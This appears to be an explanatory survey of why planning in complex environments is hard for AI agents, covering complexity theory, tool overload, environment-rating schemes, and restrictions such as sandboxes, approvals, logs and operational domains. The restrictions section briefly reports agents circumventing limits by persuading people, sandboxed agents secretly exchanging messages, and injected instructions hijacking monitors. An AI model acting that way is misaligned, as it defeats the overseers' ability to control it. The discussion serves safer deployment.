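Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Growth is polynomial if it is at most a fixed power of that length, such as its cube. To classify planning this way, they restate it as the yes-or-no question of whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least a given number K.

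| Planning problem | Class | Meaning of the class |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | P: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time |
| POMDP with no observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the calculation takes |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | NEXP: a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time |
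| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case |

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved the first three results. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proved the result for Dec-POMDPs, which model teams whose members have separate observations. The finite-horizon results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

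No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in NEXP, so the Dec-POMDP result proves that no fast general method exists. For POMDPs, the same conclusion depends on the widely held assumption that P and PSPACE differ.

The result for MDPs gives limited reassurance because it measures time against the length of a full list of the states. A developer would normally describe the refund desk with 20 facts and some rules, not a table with a million rows. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) shows that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length.

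Planning can be undecidable even in a small environment. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, studies systems equivalent to an agent with seven states, four actions and no observations. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence of actions, of any length, gives the agent more than a one-in-seven chance of ending in a chosen state.

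Discounting makes the infinite case more manageable if an approximate answer is good enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. A planner can ignore those steps, but it must still choose among an enormous number of 100-step policies. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms probably can't guarantee even a result within a constant factor of the best.

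These limits also apply to LLM agents, because a model is an algorithm too, and training doesn't remove them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that an agent with polynomial time and memory during use most likely can't always follow the best policy, even after unlimited computation in advance.

### Why separate observations make planning harder

The proof for Dec-POMDPs uses a tiling puzzle that was already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of square tile types can cover an n-by-n floor, under rules about which types can be next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of the floor at random and gives each agent the position of one of them, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile type for its square.

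The agents lose a point if they name different types for the same square, name types that the rules don't allow on neighbouring squares, or get the top-left corner wrong. Neither knows which square the other received, so they can be certain of never losing a point only if they both follow the same plan for the whole floor and that plan obeys all the rules. A perfect joint policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

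For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the task takes only about 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares. A single agent that saw both positions would usually have a much easier job, because it could name any two tiles that fit together, and a different pair next time, even if no plan for the whole floor existed.

In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose observations together reveal the entire state. Dividing the information between the agents therefore makes the problem this hard even when none of the information is missing.

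### When planning gets easier

Worst-case results may be a poor guide to ordinary problems. Golowich and colleagues point out that one of the 1987 hardness proofs relies on an agent that learns nothing about the hidden state. They ask how hard planning is if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

Take any two beliefs, b and b′, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities of each observation under them. The condition is that, for some fixed g above 0,

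‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ g × ‖b − b′‖

where ‖ ‖ means adding up the absolute differences. At the refund desk, being certain that a claim is false and being certain that it is honest differ by 2. The carrier's record reads "delivered" for 90% of false claims and 20% of honest ones, so the probabilities of the two readings differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. That makes g equal to 0.7.

With informative observations, an agent can forget its distant past. Suppose it starts by treating all S states as equally likely, when the correct belief is something else. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most

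(1 − g⁴)ᵗ × S

With two states and g at 0.7, this falls below 0.01 after 20 steps. The agent can therefore do nearly as well by looking only at recent observations, so the planner has far fewer histories to consider. The resulting algorithm takes *quasi-polynomial* time, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. The guarantee doesn't help with small problems. At the refund desk, with five steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound on the running time exceeds the number of policies.

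The refund desk also meets the condition only if each observation is new evidence. But the carrier always returns the same entry, so that entry is part of the state. Honest and false claims marked "delivered" then always look the same, which makes g zero. The shop could fix this by adding an independent source, such as a photo of the doorstep. Golowich and colleagues note more generally that a designer can often add or improve sensors but can rarely change how the environment works.

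They also show that their result is hard to improve. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even when observations are informative in their sense. Observations must also distinguish between different mixtures of states, not just between individual states.

Planning also becomes easier if only policies with a short description are considered. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this restriction moves the finite-horizon POMDP from PSPACE into a class that is probably easier. The best short policy may be much worse than the best policy overall, but it isn't always. At the refund desk, the short rule "check the record if the share of false claims is between 43% and 94%" is the best policy for claims that don't affect each other.

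### Does a capable agent need a model of its environment?

An agent that can't list every state needs more compact knowledge of how its environment behaves. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this knowledge must include a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, or whether good habits are enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent's behaviour must contain such a model.

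In their proof, the agent chooses between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 30% of the time. The robot meets its goal if it presses a left-hand button and then opens the door at most k times in 100 attempts, or if it presses a right-hand button and then opens the door more than k times. A competent robot presses the left button when k is 40 and the right one when k is 20. An observer can estimate the 30% success rate by varying k and watching where the robot switches buttons, without looking inside the robot.

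Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Suppose that for every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If δ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.07 when n is 100 and 0.007 when n is 10,000. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it acts optimally.

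An experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, and an agent that doesn't act at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which matter most to safety. If an accident follows an action one time in 1,000, the bound for n = 100 allows an error of nearly 0.005, five times the true probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard and still act as if the accident never happened.

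*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that act at random and agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, whereas the original proof used goals with a very large number of alternatives.

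The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Taking a long time carries no penalty, so after its first choice the agent can move at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

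How much this matters for real agents depends on how general they are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A refund agent, for example, can do its job well without knowing how the carrier sorts parcels. The theorems apply to an agent that could pursue any goal in its environment, including goals that involve how parcels are sorted.

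Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract an agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. This is also difficult in large environments. With a million states, three actions and ten possible results for each action, overseers would have to estimate about 30 million probabilities, each of which takes several questions. Richens and colleagues leave faster methods to future work.

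### What happens when an agent has more tools

The tools are the easiest part of an LLM agent's environment to count. The software around the model usually puts a description of every tool into the prompt, which limits how many tools can fit. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with tools from the cloud provider Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.5 had room for 125 tools, GPT-5.2 for 270 and Gemini 3 Flash for 774. One of Alibaba's security services has more than 921 tools.

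Agents also become slower and less reliable well before they fill their context window. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose one and fill in its details, and with 180 it took more than 200. Li, Song and colleagues found that as they added tools, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *LongFuncEval* (2025) found that larger tool lists cut the performance of several older models by 7% to 85%, depending on the model.

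The number of tools is only part of the explanation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies similarity between options as the main cause of mistakes when an agent chooses among many skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs). By this account, a refund agent with separate tools called "refund order", "refund item" and "reverse charge" could make more mistakes than one with dozens of clearly different tools. Better tool descriptions also help. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), rewriting the descriptions reduced the drop in performance from adding up to 150 extra tools by 29%.

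Irrelevant tools may do little harm if they are easy to tell apart. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex 25 tasks that involved diagnosing software faults. The model completed 8 with all its tools and 9 after the researchers removed two irrelevant sets, for team chat and project planning. When they also removed the tools for reading logs, it completed 6. With only 25 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

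The usual remedy for a long list of tools is a search program that picks a few likely ones for each request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested how long this shortlist should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time from lists of five, and 93.1% of the time when the length varied with the request and was usually less than five.

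But a shortlist can leave out the right tool. In one of their tests, where each request came with 50 candidates chosen to be confusingly similar, a list of five omitted the right tool 35% of the time. Li, Song and colleagues' search program included the right tools 98% of the time when it picked 15 from more than a thousand, but its lists were three times as long, and the candidates in the other test were deliberately hard to tell apart. A missing tool is a form of partial observability for the agent, which can't choose an action it doesn't know it has.

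### Checking an agent that nobody can test completely

At a million tests per second, trying all 10²⁰ ten-step sequences on the simulated phone would take about 3.5 million years. Developers therefore have to test a sample, rely on structure in the environment, or limit what the agent can do.

Random sampling measures an agent's average error rate equally well however many states the environment has. If the refund agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen claims without a serious error, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of serious errors on such claims is below 0.1%. But if the agent fails in exactly one of a million equally likely states, the 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. A dishonest customer who discovers that state can return to it repeatedly.

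If the 20 facts form four groups of five that don't affect each other, the shop needs only 32 tests to cover every combination within each group, because each test claim covers one combination from each group. Even without such groups, eight well-chosen claims can cover every combination of any two facts. These claims would expose an error that always occurs when a new customer asks for a large refund, but they could miss one that also requires a particular carrier. An LLM agent reads all the facts together, so the shop can't assume that the groups don't affect each other. It can keep them separate by splitting the job into steps and showing the model only the facts that each step needs.

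A limit can cover cases that nobody has tested. If the payment tool blocks payouts beyond a total of 500 a day, the agent can't exceed that amount in any state or by any sequence of actions, and the shop only has to check the payment tool to confirm this. The agent could still refuse every honest customer, so the shop also needs to keep sampling its decisions.

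## Rating environments and testing whether the ratings predict failure

A shop that can't test its agent in every state could try rating how complex the environment is and using the rating to predict how often the agent will fail. This would work only if different people gave the same environment roughly the same rating and agents failed more often in environments with higher ratings.

### Raters who disagree

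The World Economic Forum's white paper of November 2025 rates the environment of a robot vacuum cleaner as "moderate". A month later, Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, summarised the white paper in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* and described the same vacuum cleaner's environment as "relatively simple". The two ratings may not conflict, since Larsen was comparing the vacuum cleaner with a personal assistant that has access to sensitive data in several systems. But both documents link the amount of oversight an agent needs to the complexity of its environment, and without criteria, someone assessing a robot lawnmower would have no basis for a rating.

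One remedy is to replace the single judgement with a list of yes-or-no questions and count the yeses. Raters can still disagree, and the share of answers on which they agree makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each answer yes to a fifth of the questions. Even if they answered at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Statisticians therefore often use *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

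κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agree on 84% of these questions have a kappa of only 0.5. Random errors in the ratings also make any link with failure look weaker than it is. If they account for half of the variation in scores, each point on the scale will appear to have only half its true effect.

### An early attempt: ALFUS

Robotics researchers tried to rate environments long before LLM agents existed. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began sponsoring a working group on unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the group's results. ALFUS describes a system by the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments it can perform them in, and how little human help it needs. The group didn't want to rate systems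 by human help alone, because simple machines such as washing machines also run without it.

The rating for the environment starts from what ALFUS calls the solution ratio:

complexity = number of possible choices / number of correct choices

In the middle of a flat, open field, a robot can go in any direction, so the ratio is 1. If every possible choice is wrong, the ratio is infinite.

At the refund desk, the agent can pay, refuse or ask the carrier, and normally only one of these is best, so the ratio of available choices to correct ones is 3. It stays 3 even if the agent can't see which claims are false, because the ratio doesn't depend on whether the agent can tell which choice is correct. ALFUS therefore has separate measures for how much the system can observe and how quickly the environment changes. It also rates how hard a correct choice is to carry out, since a railway and a tunnel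 through rubble both have a ratio of 1 but the tunnel is much harder to get through.

Huang and colleagues left several of the scales "to be defined", and they had no settled rule for deciding whether a difficulty belongs to the mission or the environment. They thought a weighted average of the scores would often be adequate, but not always. For example, a robot with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics, however good its planning is, so the lower score should replace the average. They judged that combining everything into one number was possible but probably too simple.

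### METR's messiness score

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR tested a simpler rating on LLM agents. They first measured how long skilled people took to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, they then fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curves left much of the variation in success unexplained, and the researchers noticed that agents struggled with "messier" tasks, such as those where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they needed.

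To test this impression, they listed 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. Roughly nine describe the environment, and the rest describe the task or its scoring.

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Environment | A limited resource, a state that is hard to reset, likely mistakes that can't be undone, changes that happen even if the agent does nothing, effects that are hard to trace to a cause, an opponent that exploits weaknesses, coordination in real time, information the agent must seek out, no means of checking the answer |
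| Task and scoring | A real-life source, scoring that isn't fully automatic, unstated requirements, unclear scoring rules, a novel situation, a need for the agent to modify itself, a need for the agent to improve itself |

Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. They rated 97 tasks from a set called HCAST and seven from RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. The average score was 3.2 and the highest was 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

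On the HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained (R² = 0.25), so it is a weak basis for predicting the result of any one task.

The linear relationship also can't hold for much messier work. If agents complete half of the tasks with average messiness, losing 8 percentage points per additional factor would bring their success rate to zero at between nine and ten factors. They would then be unable to produce most research papers. Kwa and colleagues describe the linear relationship as a rough approximation.

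Agents improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of those tasks. So agents did worse on tasks with high messiness scores, but the scores didn't predict where they would stop improving.

Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose factors partly because they expected them to trouble current models. This probably exaggerates the effect and makes the score less useful for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had a high score, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length. No task required the agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents, although five involved writing code that could withstand an adversary. The score therefore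 hasn't been tested on tasks like those in τ²-bench, where agents have to guide a customer.

### Little signal in newer models

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks found almost no single factor that predicted success. GPT-5.4, rather than a person, explored each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have, then graded the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no. These included whether the agent could check its score with little effort, whether it could easily recover from mistakes, and whether known methods were enough. The analysis compared these grades with how much better or worse four newer models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) did than each task's length predicted.

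Before the full analysis, the author had named three factors as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect went in the unexpected direction. Of the other factors, only the sufficiency of known methods was statistically significant, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures.

The author still thinks agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and blames the weak results mainly on the method and the data. All the tasks were automatically scored software tasks, so they may have been too similar to show large differences. Some factors were vague, and the author checked only a few of GPT-5.4's grades. The estimates of human time were imperfect, and some tasks relied on websites that had changed since people attempted them. Models that cheated scored zero, even on tasks they might have completed honestly. Even so, the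 author became somewhat more doubtful that simple, measurable task properties can explain where agents do well.

The reanalysis doesn't refute METR's result, because it used different factors and models. It also mostly tested factors separately, which makes effects much harder to detect. Suppose half of 100 tasks have a given factor, and the differences between actual and predicted success have a standard deviation of 30 points. The factor's estimated effect then has a standard error of 6 points. After a correction for testing 25 factors, the effect would need to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. An effect of 8 points, the average in METR's study, would usually not be detected.

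Adding the factors together, as METR did, combines many small effects into one that is easier to detect. With an R² of 0.25 on 97 independent tasks, the standard error would be only about 1.4 points per factor. But the total doesn't show which factors caused the failures, which a shop would need to know to improve its refund desk.

### A game with adjustable complexity

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, avoided the need for raters by building a game whose complexity they could set. The agent has to collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door before it runs out of steps. Four "stressors" make this harder:

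- Partial observability: the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, some tiles stay hidden until it spends energy to reveal them, and others follow secret rules.
- A changing environment: hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another place every 50.
- Noise: the game misreports up to 20% of the tiles, and up to 10% of moves fail.
- A changing agent: at step 100, moving becomes less reliable or sensing more expensive.

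Five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes, with all four stressors switched on.

| Model | Games won, 6×6 | Games won, 8×8 | Games won, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

All five models did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on the middle one. With 50 games, most of these percentages have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the two models' gains of 8 and 10 points from the middle grid to the largest could easily be due to chance. The average for the four stronger models fell from 45% on the smallest grid to 33% on the middle one and 31.5% on the largest. Larger grids seem harder, but the results don't show a steady decline.

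Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conclude that the ranking of the models is unstable, but the evidence for changes in rank is weak. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the smallest and largest grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one. However, Gemini 3 Pro led by only one game on the smallest grid, and Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one game on the middle one.

Grid size also affects how many of the stressors an agent encounters. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models needed an average of 23 to 43 steps to win, so a typical winning game ended before the first forced move at step 50 and the change in the agent's own abilities at step 100. On the largest grid, GPT-5.2's wins took an average of 85 steps. A larger grid therefore brings both a longer route and more disruption, and the main test can't separate their effects.

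In a further set of games, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched on one factor at a time. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that forced moves can help an agent explore. That is plausible, but each result comes from only five games. An agent that wins half its games in the long run has a 38% chance of winning at most one or at least four out of five, so many of the apparent effects could be due to chance.

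They also tried to predict wins and losses from nine features of each game, such as the amount of noise and the distance to the door. The predictions were right about 60% of the time on average. Always predicting a loss would have been slightly more accurate in the main test, where the four stronger models lost 63.5% of their games. The comparison isn't exact, because the predictions also covered the single-factor games, which may have had a different share of losses. Still, 60% accuracy is little evidence that the nine features predict failure.

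### Do the features add up?

Even if a shop knew how much each feature lowered its agent's success rate, it would still need a rule for combining the effects. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks in a simple environment, 60% when some information is hidden, and 60% when the environment changes while it works. Three simple rules give very different predictions for an environment with both features.

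| Rule | Assumption | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Each feature takes away 30 percentage points | 30% |
| Multiply | Each feature takes away a third of the successes | 40% |
| Take the worst | Only the most limiting feature matters | 60% |

METR's score adds the feature ratings together. Multiplying makes sense when each feature creates a separate chance of failure, as in a task whose steps must all succeed. Taking the worst rating makes sense in cases like Huang and colleagues' robot with poor perception. The shop would need about 180 runs with both features present to reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 40% one, even if it already knew the other success rates exactly.

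All three rules in the table fail when features interact. At the refund desk, timeouts and irreversible payments each do little harm on their own, but together they can cost the shop a lot of money if the agent retries blindly. Tests of either feature alone would find almost no harm, so every rule would predict almost none from the two together. Huang and colleagues give the example of a light vehicle that may cross clay easily in dry weather but hardly move on it after heavy rain, so neither the soil nor the weather has a fixed score.

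Interactions between factors are also too numerous to measure from existing tasks. METR's 16 factors form 120 pairs, which is more than the 104 tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench combined. Developers can still study the few pairs they have reason to worry about, such as unreliable tools combined with irreversible actions.

### Difficulty depends on the agent

The same environment can be hard for one agent and easy for another. Huang and colleagues note that a large ground vehicle can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, while a small one has the opposite problem. They preferred a measure of the environment that didn't depend on the vehicle, but recognised that properties such as its size, sensors and wheels may be critical.

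METR found a similar reversal when it tried to make a task messier. The original task was to find a fact in a report stored among many files. In the messier version, the files and folders had meaningless names, and the instructions no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes on average, up from 24, but OpenAI's o1 model improved from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the report was actually called "ARA report". The model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to look for, it searched more widely. The transcripts support this explanation, but the experiment had only about 100 runs. If those were split evenly between the two versions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

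How long a task takes a person also depends on how familiar they are with the setting. METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Three models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. A shop that judges difficulty by how long its experienced clerks take could therefore badly overestimate what a new agent can do.

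Still, some difficulty is common to different agents. When one model in METR's study did better or worse on a task than the task's length predicted, other models tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.38. If difficulty depended only on the match between model and task, the correlation would be close to zero. But the models had similar training and mostly ran in the same software, so they may share weaknesses that a different kind of agent wouldn't have.

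A deployer can measure the effect of a task feature directly by changing only that feature and running the same agent on both versions. Gaia2 does this by stopping the clock while the agent thinks. The result applies only to that agent and task, but the deployer learns more than by comparing messy tasks with tidy ones, which also differ in many other ways.

### Difficulty is not danger

Even a rating that perfectly predicted failure would not show how much harm each failure does. Suppose the refund agent misjudges 20% of claims for phone cases, at a cost of 5 per mistake, and 1% of claims for laptops, at a cost of 300 per mistake. Phone case claims are much harder for the agent, but its mistakes on them cost the shop an average of 1 per claim, compared with 3 for laptop claims.

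A hard task isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Searching for a proof that a computer will check before anyone uses it can be very hard but is almost harmless, while deleting a live database is easy and can be disastrous. METR's score combines difficulty and potential harm. A task gets one point if a fairly weak human expert would be likely to make an irreversible mistake early on, the same number it gets if its scoring isn't fully automatic. This factor covers only mistakes that reduce the agent's score on the task, so it leaves out damage that the scoring ignores.

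In the grid game, where running into hazards lowers the score, the agents that won most often didn't avoid the most penalties. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38% of its games with an average score of −22.3, while GPT-5 mini won 30% with an average of −2.2. These averages exclude lost games, so they don't show which agent incurred fewer penalties overall.

Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do. This works reasonably well for a vehicle that might get stuck, but it leaves out the size of the loss. They also acknowledge that some risk may remain even when a system meets every requirement. Measuring risk by this gap can also mislead when the agent is the source of the danger. A weaker group of agents than the one on ExploitGym would probably have done less harm, because attacking Hugging Face took considerable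 skill.

In its May 2026 playbook for organisations that adopt agents, the World Economic Forum pays more attention to consequences. It asks organisations to list "consequential events", which are outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or other impact, and to decide in advance where a person must step in. It also sorts deployments into three tiers:

1. The agent works inside one organisation.
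2. It deals with other organisations on a shared platform.
3. It deals with other organisations across several platforms, with no central authority.

If the refund agent started negotiating with customers' agents on other platforms, it would move from the first tier to the third. The claims might be no harder to judge, but the shop could no longer rely on its own accounts and permissions to tell who it was dealing with.

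The cost of a failure also depends on how much the agent can pay out, whether the shop can get the money back, and how soon someone would notice.

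## Restricting the environment to make deployment safer

The shop can change all three by capping what the agent pays out, holding each payment for three days so that a clerk can cancel it, and having someone read the agent's log every evening. None of this requires a better model, and restrictions like these are the main practical response to a complex environment.

A restriction can never help an ideal agent. If A′ is a smaller set of permitted actions taken from A, the best expected total reward in an MDP satisfies

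V*(s; A′) ≤ V*(s; A)

for every state s, because an agent with the larger set could always ignore the extra actions. Restrictions help real agents because real agents misuse some of their permissions. Suppose the refund agent refuses 100 claims and only 60 of them are false. Compared with paying them all, the refusals save 6,000 on the false claims and cost 12,000 in honest customers. The shop would be 6,000 better off if the agent couldn't refuse claims at all. The permission is worth granting only if the agent's refusals clear the usual 75% threshold.

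### Six restrictions and what they cost

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for operating agents safely. In their hypothetical example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The company running the assistant could have prevented this by requiring approval for purchases, and the airline could have prevented it by requiring a person's consent. The guidance from 2026 mostly refines the same measures.

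| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permitted actions | The number of options | The agent can't do some useful work |
| Reversible actions first | Permanent damage | Delay, and no high-value work at the start |
| Approval for consequential steps | Unchecked actions with serious effects | Waiting, and tired reviewers |
| Sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) | Contact with other actors and lasting effects | Someone still has to apply the results to the real system |
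| Fuller logs | What the overseer can't see | Privacy, and the expense of reading them |
| Known counterparties only | Opponents and strangers | Lost business |

An agent may be able to get around a limit on its actions through a person or another agent. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to send email could persuade a person to take the forbidden step for it, so they recommend network controls that confine the agent to monitored channels. Under the World Economic Forum's 2026 rule, an agent that acts at another's request has only the permissions that both agents have. If the refund agent can pay up to 200 and asks a bookkeeping agent that can pay up to 5,000 to make a payment, the bookkeeping agent should still pay no more than 200.

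The Forum advises organisations to start with work where errors have minor consequences and are reversible. At the refund desk, the three-day hold makes payments reversible, but every honest customer has to wait three days. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than those that need approval in advance.

Reviewers can catch fewer mistakes when they must approve every decision than when they approve only a few. Suppose the agent makes 500 decisions a day and 5 are wrong. A clerk who has to approve all 500 might catch 30% of the mistakes, or 1.5 a day. If the clerk instead reviews only the 50 largest refunds, which contain 3 of the mistakes, and catches 90% of those, that is 2.7 a day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agent down when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding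 known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Even an alert reviewer needs enough context to judge a request, and reviewers often have only a partial view.

A sandbox changes more features at once than any other measure in the table, since the agent meets no real customers and can't do permanent damage to the live system. But a sandbox only works if it keeps the agent isolated. Shavit and colleagues doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and in July 2026 the supposedly isolated agents that METR later investigated found a way to exchange messages.

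Logs make the agent's environment more observable to the overseer without changing that environment. Reading them is expensive. Using a second copy of the same model to check everything the agent writes may double the computing bill, and a smaller, cheaper monitor may miss problems. Hidden instructions that hijack the agent may also hijack the model reading its log.

Restricting an agent to known counterparties keeps out many adversaries. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A shop could let its agent handle claims only from customers with a long purchase history, but new customers whose parcels go missing would then have to deal with a clerk.

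### Operational design domains

Developers of driverless cars restrict the environment to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the automated system is designed to work. On the scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only inside its domain. A Level 5 vehicle, which does not exist yet, would have no such limits.

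A domain is useful only if someone, or the system itself, can check whether each condition holds. A rainfall limit is therefore more useful than "good weather", which is too vague to check. The invented example below shows how a developer might write a domain for a driverless taxi, and includes a version for the refund agent.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Orders from the shop's own website |
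| Limit | Roads with speed limits up to 45 mph | Refunds up to 200 |
| Surroundings | Less than 5 mm of rain an hour, no flood warning | Carrier's database updated within the last day |
| Other actors | Normal traffic, no police directing cars by hand | Customers with a verified account |
| Outside the domain | Stop somewhere safe and contact a remote assistant | Leave the claim open and pass it to a clerk |

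Developers revise these domains as they learn. On April 20, 2026, an empty car from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road in Texas. Waymo began narrowing the conditions in which its cars could operate that same day, using weather-related controls and map changes as an interim measure while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall report from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (2026). It later recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving after problems at construction zones, until it could find the causes, according to another NHTSA recall report (2026).

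Restricting the environment isn't always practical. Waymo's cars sometimes started moving to avoid blocking traffic when they should have stayed stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations for this between September 25 and November 14, 2025. A city taxi service can't easily avoid school buses, and Waymo instead updated the software in all the affected cars.

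### The crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In the journal version, the human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo used, which excluded freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

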